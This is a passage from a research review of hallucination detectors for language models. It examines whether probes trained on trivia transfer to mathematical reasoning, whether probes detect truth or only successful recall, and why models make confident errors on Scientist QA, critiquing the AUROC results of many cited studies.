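Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on five other datasets.

| Test data | Example | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | the four holy books of the Hindu religion | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years | when Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.68–0.83 |
| Cities | which country Hungerford is in | 0.73–0.88 |
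| Olympic medals | who won a gymnastics gold in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 604 minus 866 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | word problems with several steps | 0.50–0.60 |

The probes carry over fairly well to other facts. On questions about birth years and cities, they also beat a classifier given only the question's text for all six models, which suggests that the probes use information about the model itself as well as clues in the question.

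On five of the six models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe does better on simple arithmetic than on trivia. Their conclusion that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to different directions is therefore too broad. The probe fails specifically on word problems. A calculation such as 531 × 955 is visibly harder than 5 + 2, so the probe may only have to recognise a hard calculation, whereas the difficulty of a word problem depends on steps that the question doesn't spell out.

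Training the probes on more trivia questions doesn't help them on GSM8K. They reach their full performance on TriviaQA with about 2,560 training questions, but their GSM8K scores stay near chance even with more than 48,000. Choosing the best layer based on the GSM8K results raises those scores only to between 0.55 and 0.68.

Training on GSM8K itself helps more. These probes classify 65–67% of the problems correctly, compared with 50% for probes trained on trivia. Guessing also seems to give 50% on this measure, even though the models get most of the problems wrong. Probes trained and tested on TriviaQA get 67–75% right. The hidden states therefore contain nearly as much usable information about success on word problems as about success on trivia, but the trivia probes don't detect the information about word problems.

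The test also used an unusual prompt, which showed three solved problems with only the final number and so encouraged the models to answer without writing any steps. The models got between 11% and 44% of the GSM8K problems right. The test therefore measured whether a probe can predict, from the question alone, that a model will solve a multi-step problem without writing out the steps.

### Transfer between other kinds of task

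A year earlier, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. On an unfamiliar dataset, the probes rarely scored much higher than a simple detector based on the probability of the answer's least likely token. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, so they did carry some information about correctness, but this is weak evidence for a general signal of truth because the token probabilities gave similar results.

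Their method also made transfer look stronger. They chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and they counted a backwards ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7.

Probes transferred among tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth. However, probes trained on TriviaQA worked better on mathematics than probes trained on mathematics did on TriviaQA, which doesn't fit that conclusion, and they had no explanation for it.

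Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on trivia. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) later studied individual neurons across six subjects and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

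The classifiers averaged 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. Those trained on TriviaQA scored 0.86 on TriviaQA, 0.60 on school science and 0.58 on legal questions. They scored 0.51 on finding security flaws in code, but this is weak evidence about transfer because even classifiers trained on code reached only 0.59 on that task.

Transfer between law and science was better, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects use similar logical reasoning, but the datasets' shared multiple-choice format could alone explain the result. Some other scores were far below chance, including 0.21 for one model when a classifier trained on code was tested on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as neurons playing opposite roles in the two subjects. A simpler possibility is that a classifier trained on a task with two possible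 answers learns which one the model tends to get wrong, and on another dataset that can be the other answer.

Some of these tests used as few as 26 answers, and none of the subjects was mathematics. The study is good evidence that a detector trained on one subject may need retraining for another, but weaker evidence that reasoning in particular causes the problem.

### When scores shift between subjects

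Even a detector with no training can be sensitive to the subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tests three statistics on sentences that the researchers wrote themselves, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", with right or wrong numbers. One statistic, the hidden score, measures how widely the hidden states of a text's tokens spread out. If H is the matrix with one row for each of the m tokens, the score is

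(1/m) log det(HHᵀ)

Another, the attention score, measures how strongly each token attends to itself. On the largest errors, it scores between 0.65 and 0.86 when tested separately on multiplication, the years of historical events and counting words, but only 0.60 when the three subjects are pooled.

Pooling subjects lowers the AUROC because the normal level of the score differs between them. If a right and a wrong multiplication score 1 and 2, and a right and a wrong date score 5 and 6, the detector ranks each pair correctly. But it also rates the right date as more likely to be wrong than the wrong multiplication, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The best layer also differs between subjects, and is near the end of the model for multiplication and mostly near the middle for history and counting.

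To correct for the shift, the researchers raised and lowered the number in each answer by 1, 2 or 5 and measured how far the original's score stood out from the altered copies' scores. On the smallest errors, this raised the pooled hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96. That figure probably overstates how well the correction works, because the researchers made the wrong answers by changing right ones in the same way, so altering a slightly wrong answer will often produce the right one.

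A uniform shift in scores can't explain why the trivia probes failed on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each dataset, so raising or lowering every GSM8K score by the same amount would not have changed the result.

### A probe for invented names that works on mathematics

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that a probe trained on facts can work on reasoning. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues asked models for long, detailed answers about people, court cases, medicine and other factual topics. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check each name, date, quantity and citation, and labelled it as supported or not. The training data also included short TriviaQA answers, but no mathematics.

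The linear probe reads the hidden state of every token at a layer 95% of the way through the model and estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented detail. A solution to a MATH problem contains no such details to check, so the highest token score is used as the score for the whole solution. A second version, the LoRA probe, also makes small trainable changes to the model.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B first and Llama-3.3-70B second.

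| Detector | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

The linear probe's score is 0.07 to 0.08 lower on mathematics than on trivia. This may overstate the loss, because the trivia test included only questions that the model got right or wrong all five times, which are probably easier to tell apart. On MATH, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct solutions, the probe catches 57% of the smaller model's wrong solutions and 69% of the larger model's.

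Solution length may explain part of the MATH result. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, and a longer solution has more tokens that could produce a high maximum score. The table has no baseline that uses length alone. However, perplexity and token entropy also used the highest token score and did worse, so length probably isn't the only reason for the probe's success.

To compute semantic entropy, Obeso and colleagues had a language model extract the final answer from each of ten solutions before grouping them, the fix that seemed promising for GSM8K. This version scores 0.85 on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Li and colleagues' version was near chance on GSM8K with the same model. The datasets and sampling differ, but the result supports the idea that faulty grouping caused much of the earlier failure.

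### Probes trained on reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe directly on reasoning. They split long solutions from six reasoning models at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece ended in an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled these answers right or wrong. The probe predicted these labels from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece. It could include a small extra layer, but a purely linear probe often worked just as well.

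With a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on older problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) scored above 0.9 on the 2025 problems. That test set has only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems, and answers to the same problem aren't independent, so the exact score is uncertain.

The transfer results draw on larger test sets. KnowLogic, the logic dataset in the table, consists of multiple-choice puzzles.

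| Trained on → tested on | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MATH | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| KnowLogic → GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| KnowLogic → MATH | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K → KnowLogic | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| MATH → KnowLogic | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Transfer is good for the Qwen model and patchy for QwQ, whose MATH probe nearly fails on GSM8K. Low scores on KnowLogic don't necessarily indicate poor transfer, because even the Llama probe trained on KnowLogic reaches only 0.67 there. (The tables for the other models repeat the Llama model's scores for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, apparently by mistake, so they can't show how much those probes lose.)

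Zhang and colleagues showed that wrong answers in mathematics can be detected from hidden states, and that a probe trained on one kind of reasoning can work on another. They used no factual questions, so their results don't show that a trivia probe works on mathematics.

### Why do the results differ?

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. Moreno Cencerrado et al.'s probe scored 0.50 on GSM8K and Obeso et al.'s scored 0.86 on MATH, though both read activations from about layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

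The position of the token the probe reads matters much more. Orgad and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset at different tokens. On mathematics, moving from the end of the question to the end of the final answer raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.92 with Mistral-7B and from 0.72 to 0.95 with Llama-3-8B. On TriviaQA, the gains were only 0.09 and 0.06. It makes sense that mathematics gains more, because a mistake in the third step of a solution hasn't happened yet when the model finishes reading the question.

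Zhang and colleagues likewise found that AUROC rose as the probe read closer to an intermediate answer. Neither study shows that reading later would make the trivia probe work on GSM8K. Orgad and colleagues found that probes tested on a new dataset did little better than token probabilities, even when read at the best token for that dataset, so reading later isn't enough for every pair of tasks.

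The studies also differ in whether the model writes out its working, and the effect of this on transfer is still conjecture. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompted the models to give only a number. Obeso and colleagues' probe had access to every step of a full solution and could respond to a single suspicious token. Vaddi and Vaddi compared direct answers with step-by-step ones, and the average score within a subject rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81. That comparison doesn't show whether reasoning improves transfer, and it includes no mathematics.

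A probe that reads a full solution may also rely more on the text than on the internal state of the model that wrote it. When Obeso and colleagues ran their LoRA probes on answers written by other models, scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A probe that reads only the question has no answer text to rely on.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model on long reasoning strengthens the signal a probe detects, because their probe did much worse on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B than on its reasoning version. But they also had less training data for the probe on the ordinary model, with one example per problem instead of about six. Training the model on long reasoning can't be essential, since Obeso and colleagues reached 0.85 on MATH with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

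In a separate experiment, Obeso and colleagues found that the length of the training text affects how well a probe transfers. They trained some probes only on short TriviaQA answers and others only on long factual ones. On long answers, the short-text probes scored about 0.10 lower than the long-text probes, however many training examples they had. On TriviaQA, the long-text probes were less than 0.05 behind. Training on long text doesn't guarantee transfer, though. The detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth's summaries and descriptions fell to near chance on SQuAD. Obeso and colleagues compared the two kinds of training only on factual tests, so it is unknown whether a probe trained only on trivia would have done as well on MATH when applied to full solutions.

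## What does a probe read: truth, or successful recall?

Probes trained on trivia work fairly well on other facts but can fail completely on word problems. One explanation is that they detect whether the model retrieved a stored fact rather than whether its answer is true. Suppose a model correctly recalls that Jane Austen was born in 1775 and Charles Dickens in 1812, then says they were born 47 years apart. Only the subtraction is wrong, so a probe that detects successful recall would not flag the answer.

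For factual questions, there is good evidence for this recall hypothesis. For reasoning, the evidence is indirect and easy to overstate.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, start from an account of how a model completes a sentence about where Barack Obama was born. Early layers gather information about Obama at the tokens of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into a city. If the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, this process can produce "Chicago" instead of Honolulu, and the hidden states will look much as they do when the model is right. (Their example of a correct use of the association is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there, so the example is itself an error of the kind they describe.)

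To test the idea, they gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. The model got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name to the last token and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If P and Q are the distributions before and after blocking, and M is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

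½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing. Wrong answers that changed more than the average right answer counted as associated hallucinations (1,406), and the rest as unassociated (7,381).

The table gives each signal's AUROC at separating the two kinds of hallucination from right answers.

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
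|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe of attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, in the last row, contain no information about the model's internal state, yet they come within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated hallucinations. Much of what the probes detect in those cases could be that the person is obscure.

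The low scores on associated hallucinations are partly a result of the sorting rule, which selects errors that depend on the person's name at least as much as right answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which the sorting did not use, and associated hallucinations again behaved like right answers. They then trained the model to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

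Still, 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond recall. Associated hallucinations also make up only 16% of all errors, though their share rises to nearly 30% for the people with the most page views.

### Comparing a model with its peers

If a probe detects recall, it should work best on the hidden states of the model doing the recalling, since another model may remember different facts. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They treat a hidden state h as a combination of two parts:

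h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

Public information is anything about the question that another model could also represent, such as its topic. Private information is specific to one model, such as whether that model retrieved the answer. Public information can still predict one model's weaknesses. If Llama is bad at geometry, a probe can learn to predict Llama's mistakes on geometry questions from Gemma's hidden states, as long as those states encode the topic.

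Each model answered the questions, and the researchers marked its answers right or wrong. They then trained a self-probe to predict those marks from the model's own hidden state at the last token of the question. An external probe predicted the same marks from another model's hidden state at the same token. If private information helps, the self-probe should be more accurate than the external probe.

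On the full test sets, Gemma's self-probe was the only one that clearly beat the best external probe on factual questions, and none did on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after training on the task, predicted Llama-3-70B's correctness better than Llama itself did. Seo and colleagues also found that much of a probe's success can come from the question alone.

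However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If a probe of Gemma's hidden states predicted perfectly whether Gemma would be right, it would also be correct about Llama on about 80% of the factual questions, even if it contained no information about Llama. This overlap could hide any private information that Llama has.

### Where the models disagree

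Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe, averaged over layers, from a run that added the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model being predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
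| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The first three datasets are factual. HotpotQA counts as factual here because the models had to answer its questions without the accompanying documents. Self-probes have a small advantage on nearly all of the factual datasets and none on MATH.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, but this isn't a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the external probe's shortfall from a perfect score that the self-probe makes up:

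(self − external)/(1 − external)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the shortfall, which implies scores of about 0.53 and 0.50. By the same calculation, the other self-probes score between about 0.50 and 0.58 on TriviaQA. This evidence suggests that private information exists but hardly helps to detect errors on the questions that isolate it.

The test also handicaps external probes. Where two models disagree, any private information the external model has about its own success misleads the external probe, so the self-probe could win even if its own model had no private information. An advantage for the self-probe therefore shows that at least one of the two models has some. On MATH, external probes did just as well despite this handicap, which makes that result more convincing.

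The advantage also depends on depth. On factual questions, it is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliable around layers 10 to 15 and then grows, as one would expect if the model gradually retrieves a memory. On MATH, it stays near zero throughout. On GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school arithmetic problems, external probes do better at most depths. However, each pair of models disagrees on only 142 to 216 problems, too few for a precise comparison.

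### Predictable without being private

Errors on MATH are at least as predictable from the question as errors on trivia. At the best layer, the differences that Ashuach and colleagues report for the full test sets imply self-probe scores of roughly 0.76 to 0.86 on MATH for the three smaller models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. The model has no private advantage on MATH because another model's hidden states predict its errors equally well.

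Those hidden states probably encode the topic and difficulty of the problem. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses…", and trained new probes on those sentences. On MATH, the new probes kept 76% of the original probes' advantage over chance, about the same as on TriviaQA (75%). A word such as "eigenvalue" suggests a hard problem. On GSM1K, the new probes fell to chance, presumably because a list of nouns such as "savings account" doesn't show how many steps a problem takes.

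Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that a model's hidden states before it answers reflect a difficulty specific to that model, which predicts its failures better than human difficulty ratings do. This doesn't show that the prediction requires the model's own hidden states, because they didn't test another model's, and public information can predict weaknesses specific to one model.

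Problem difficulty can also make a probe appear to track a model's reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After only four tokens of each solution, a probe scored 0.85 when solutions to different problems were pooled. When Bulut compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, it scored 0.50, and it stayed near chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens. The probe had detected which problems were hard rather than which attempts would fail. Bulut also ranked 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, and this ranking scored 0.87.

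### The question comes before the working

The comparison between facts and mathematics is uneven because Ashuach and colleagues' probes read the last token of the question. By then, a model may already have retrieved the fact it needs, since retrieval begins as it processes the subject's name. On mathematics, however, the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working after the probe took its reading, so there may have been nothing private to detect yet. The recall hypothesis predicts the result on MATH, but we would also expect that result if faulty steps leave a clear trace when they happen.

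One result from Lugoloobi and colleagues fits this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network given the same hidden states still scored 0.76, so the hidden states still held much of the information, but in a form less accessible to a linear probe.

Studies that probe the model while it works out an answer are therefore more relevant. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and probed the hidden state at the equals sign. One probe recovered the first digit of the answer the model was about to give, and another the first digit of the true sum. Both were over 90% accurate, even though the model got half the additions wrong. Classifiers built on this information detected errors with over 90% accuracy, and with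 over 80% accuracy on single steps of GSM8K problems that need only addition.

The model seems to have done at least part of the addition itself, rather than the probes doing all of it, because the numbers to be added were readable at layer 5 but the sum became readable only in much later layers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on a task with about 50 possible answers, where a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases that the model got wrong. So an error in processing can be detectable from the model's internal state, at least when the step is simple.

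Evidence from whole solutions is weaker. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that a probe applied after the first step of a MATH solution scores 0.79, against 0.59 for a classifier applied to the text of that step. They conclude that the model is aware of its error but conceals it. But the classifier was not given the question, so the probe may only have detected that the problem was hard.

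They did compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. With four ordinary models, the wrong solutions got higher error scores on average, but with a reasoning model they did not. These differences were of little use for choosing a solution. When the probe chose from 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. A probe that could reliably tell right from wrong solutions to the same problem should have done much better.

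The clearest result of this kind comes from logic puzzles. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty can't explain this, since both attempts were at the same puzzle. Failed recall of a stored fact can't explain it either, because each puzzle supplies its own facts and rules. But another language model trained on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the information was also available in the text. The result on GSM8K was inconclusive because the model made too few mistakes.

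Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted Qwen3-8B from many points in each failed solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. Their probe missed 81% of the failures in which one step ended almost all chance of success, but only 47% of those that stayed recoverable to the end. These results don't clearly support the recall hypothesis. The high miss rate for single fatal steps by an otherwise capable model fits the hypothesis, but the miss rate was about as high on problems the model could almost never solve. A differently trained probe on the same layers also reversed the pattern, missing a larger share of the failures that stayed recoverable than of those caused by a single fatal step.

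### What would settle the question

The recall hypothesis could mean that faulty deductions leave no trace in the hidden states, but the results on addition count against that. It could also mean something weaker, that probes trained on trivia learn to detect only recall. The probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on invented names and dates scores about 0.85 on MATH, which is some evidence against the weaker claim too. However, they didn't compare solutions to the same problem, so the score might reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

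Questions like the one about Austen and Dickens would allow a direct test of whether a probe reads truth or successful recall. A model would answer each question many times, writing down both dates before subtracting. Researchers would apply a probe trained only on trivia to the hidden states just after each date and just after the final result. They would separate the answers with a wrong date from those with two right dates and a wrong subtraction, then compare the probe's scores for each group with its scores for correct answers to the same question.

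If the modest version is right, the probe will catch many of the wrong dates but score about 0.5 on the wrong subtractions. It will also miss wrong dates that are strongly associated with the subject, such as 1813 for Austen's birth, the year *Pride and Prejudice* appeared. A score clearly above 0.5 on the subtractions would refute the modest version. If a new probe trained on subtraction errors also scored 0.5, that would support the stronger claim that these errors leave no trace.

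Running a second model over the same written solutions would then show whether the information is specific to the model that wrote them. If the bad subtractions can be detected equally well from the second model's hidden states, a detector doesn't need access to the original model.

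## Why do detectors miss errors when the model knows the facts?

A model can recall two dates correctly and still subtract them wrongly. Even when no calculation is needed, it can answer several factual questions correctly when they are asked separately, yet give a wrong answer to a question that depends on all of those facts. One explanation is that a familiar association outweighs the detail that should settle the question. If the association is strong enough, the model may be as confident as when it is right, so most detectors have little to distinguish the error from a correct answer.

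### A familiar association against a decisive detail

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, described an early version of this idea. When a question contains several conditions, some can overshadow others, and errors become more common as the gap in popularity between the conditions grows. Hu, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, developed a mathematical account of such errors, which they call inference misalignment.

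In one of their examples, the model must decide whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics "but did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The last clause rules out Einstein, so the answer is Fermi. But texts about special relativity nearly always mention Einstein, and few discuss who did not formulate it. The phrase may therefore make the model more likely to answer Einstein, despite the "not".

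In the account, the model responds to some feature of the prompt, called a key, and the key leads it to a task, such as recalling who is linked with a theory. The model doesn't commit to one pair of key and task. Its probability for an answer y to a prompt z is a weighted sum over all of them:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

The first factor is the weight of key k with task t, and the second is the probability of the answer if the model follows that pair. Suppose only two pairs matter. The shortcut goes from "special relativity" to Einstein and has a weight of 0.8. The correct path goes from "did not formulate" to ruling Einstein out, with a weight of 0.2. If each path gives its own answer 95% of the time, the probability of "Einstein" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The model has everything it needs to answer "Fermi", but will usually say "Einstein". (These weights are invented,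 since nobody can read them off a real model.)

### How much does the theorem assume?

Hu and colleagues prove that the shortcut answer will be at least as probable as the correct one, given three assumptions:

- Only two keys and two tasks have any real weight.
- The rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weight, which depends only on how often each occurs in the training data.
- Each path leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and the shortcut is at least as sure of its answer as the correct path is.

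If π is the frequency of a pair of key and task in the training data, the result for this example is roughly

P(Einstein | z) / P(Fermi | z) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct)] × [P(Einstein | z; shortcut) / P(Fermi | z; correct)] ≳ 1

The proof depends mostly on the second assumption. A shortcut is by definition the more frequent pair, so if nothing in the prompt can shift the odds, the model has to choose the shortcut. It would then get every question with such a shortcut wrong, however clearly worded. The proof also drops a correction factor because it is bounded, but a bounded factor below 1 can still reverse the result when the two frequencies are close.

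Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is limited. They expect it to hold when the two keys rarely appear together in training, because the model then has little chance to learn which one matters. They also give a looser version in which the prompt can multiply or divide each path's weight by up to B. The shortcut is then certain to dominate only if it is more than B² times as frequent as the correct path (more than nine times if B = 3). They measured neither B nor the frequencies for the models they tested, so the bound can't be checked against those models' errors.

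Another of their examples has been tested more directly. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models a version of this question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the log-odds of walking over driving with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed.

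The car wash prompt lowered the log-odds of walking by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, which divides the odds by about 7 to 24,000. Other differences in wording could explain some of this drop, but it is hard to reconcile with the strict assumption, under which the odds would not change and the two curves would coincide. Six of the seven models still favoured walking at 100 metres because the short distance had a stronger effect than the car wash. That fits the looser version of the assumption, in which the constraint affects the choice but too weakly to change it.

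The same researchers also found that models sometimes act on a constraint that isn't there, which an overpowering everyday cue can't explain. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the constraint. All ten models tested on these pairs acted as if the constraint still applied in 12% to 39% of trials, and they made this mistake more often than they missed a real constraint.

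Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't explain why detectors fail. It requires only that the wrong answer be at least as likely as the right one. A model that outputs "Einstein" 55% of the time satisfies it, but repeated samples would often disagree. For the error to be confident, the shortcut has to make the wrong answer much more likely than the right one.

### Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues built the Scientist QA dataset to test whether models make such errors when they know the facts. They began with the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and used a text-embedding model to find the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that broadly fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out exactly one of them. Filtering left 2,925 questions.

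One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. If it answered both of these probe questions correctly, they counted the facts as known. (A probe question is unrelated to a probe of hidden states.)

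They tested four models, each with two settings for how much it reasons before answering, and without web search:

| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Error rate when both facts are known | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
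| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Gemini's low error rates may owe something to its part in writing the questions.

Claude probably rarely passed both yes-or-no probe questions by luck. In each pair, the right answer to one question is "yes" and to the other "no". A model that knew nothing and said "yes" with probability p would get both right with probability p(1 − p), and both wrong with the same probability. With low reasoning, Claude got both wrong on only 25 questions, so it probably passed only about 25 by pure guessing, far fewer than the 424 errors it made on questions where it had passed both.

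The errors nearly vanish when the prompt includes both scientists' profiles. Six of the eight configurations then make no mistakes, and the worst has an error rate of 3.4%. So the models can easily compare two sets of facts, but they sometimes fail to use a fact they know when the question doesn't ask for it directly. Scientist QA therefore tests whether a model recalls the right fact when it needs it more than it tests deduction, unlike a long arithmetic problem. This is consistent with the large gains that Claude and DeepSeek make with more reasoning, which gives a model the chance to write down the missing fact.

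The evidence that frequent associations cause these errors is weaker. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found that errors were less common in all eight configurations when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise. On the simplest reading of the account, errors should be more common in those cases, because a more famous name should have a stronger pull.

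They conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university, rather than fame itself. That is possible, but they didn't measure how often those links occur in the training data. It may also be that models know more about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. Results from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning are consistent with this. When it got only one of the two probe questions right, it answered the main question wrong 46% of the time if it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, and 32% of the time if it had missed the other fact.

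### Do the known facts make these errors hard to detect?

Hu and colleagues ran several detectors on Scientist QA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than the four above. These are the AUROC scores:

| Detector | Both facts known | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| Probe of a middle layer | 0.730 | 0.646 |
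| MiniCheck, given both profiles | 0.926 | 0.987 |

MiniCheck is an evidence-based detector. In this version, it measures how well the profiles support the model's answer and subtracts their support for the other candidate. Its high scores show that the errors are easy to find with the right documents, but a user who had both profiles would have little need for the model's answer.

The detectors without documents do poorly, but the second column suggests that this is not because the model knows the facts. That column includes many questions on which Llama lacked the relevant knowledge. If ignorance produces doubt, errors on those questions should be easier to detect. Yet semantic entropy scores only 0.01 higher there, and SelfCheckGPT and both probes score lower, some slightly and some clearly.

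The format of the question may matter more. A model that doesn't know where an obscure painter was born can name five different cities, and that variation reveals its ignorance. In Scientist QA it can choose only between two names, so ignorance and a wrong association can produce the same answers. Semantic entropy would also score near 0.5 if the model's answers varied as often on questions it got right as on those it got wrong, so such a score doesn't prove that the errors are confident.

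The models' own confidence is also an inconsistent guide to whether their answers are right. When asked how sure it was, DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. Gemini with low reasoning gave more useful ratings, averaging 97 when right and 76 when wrong.

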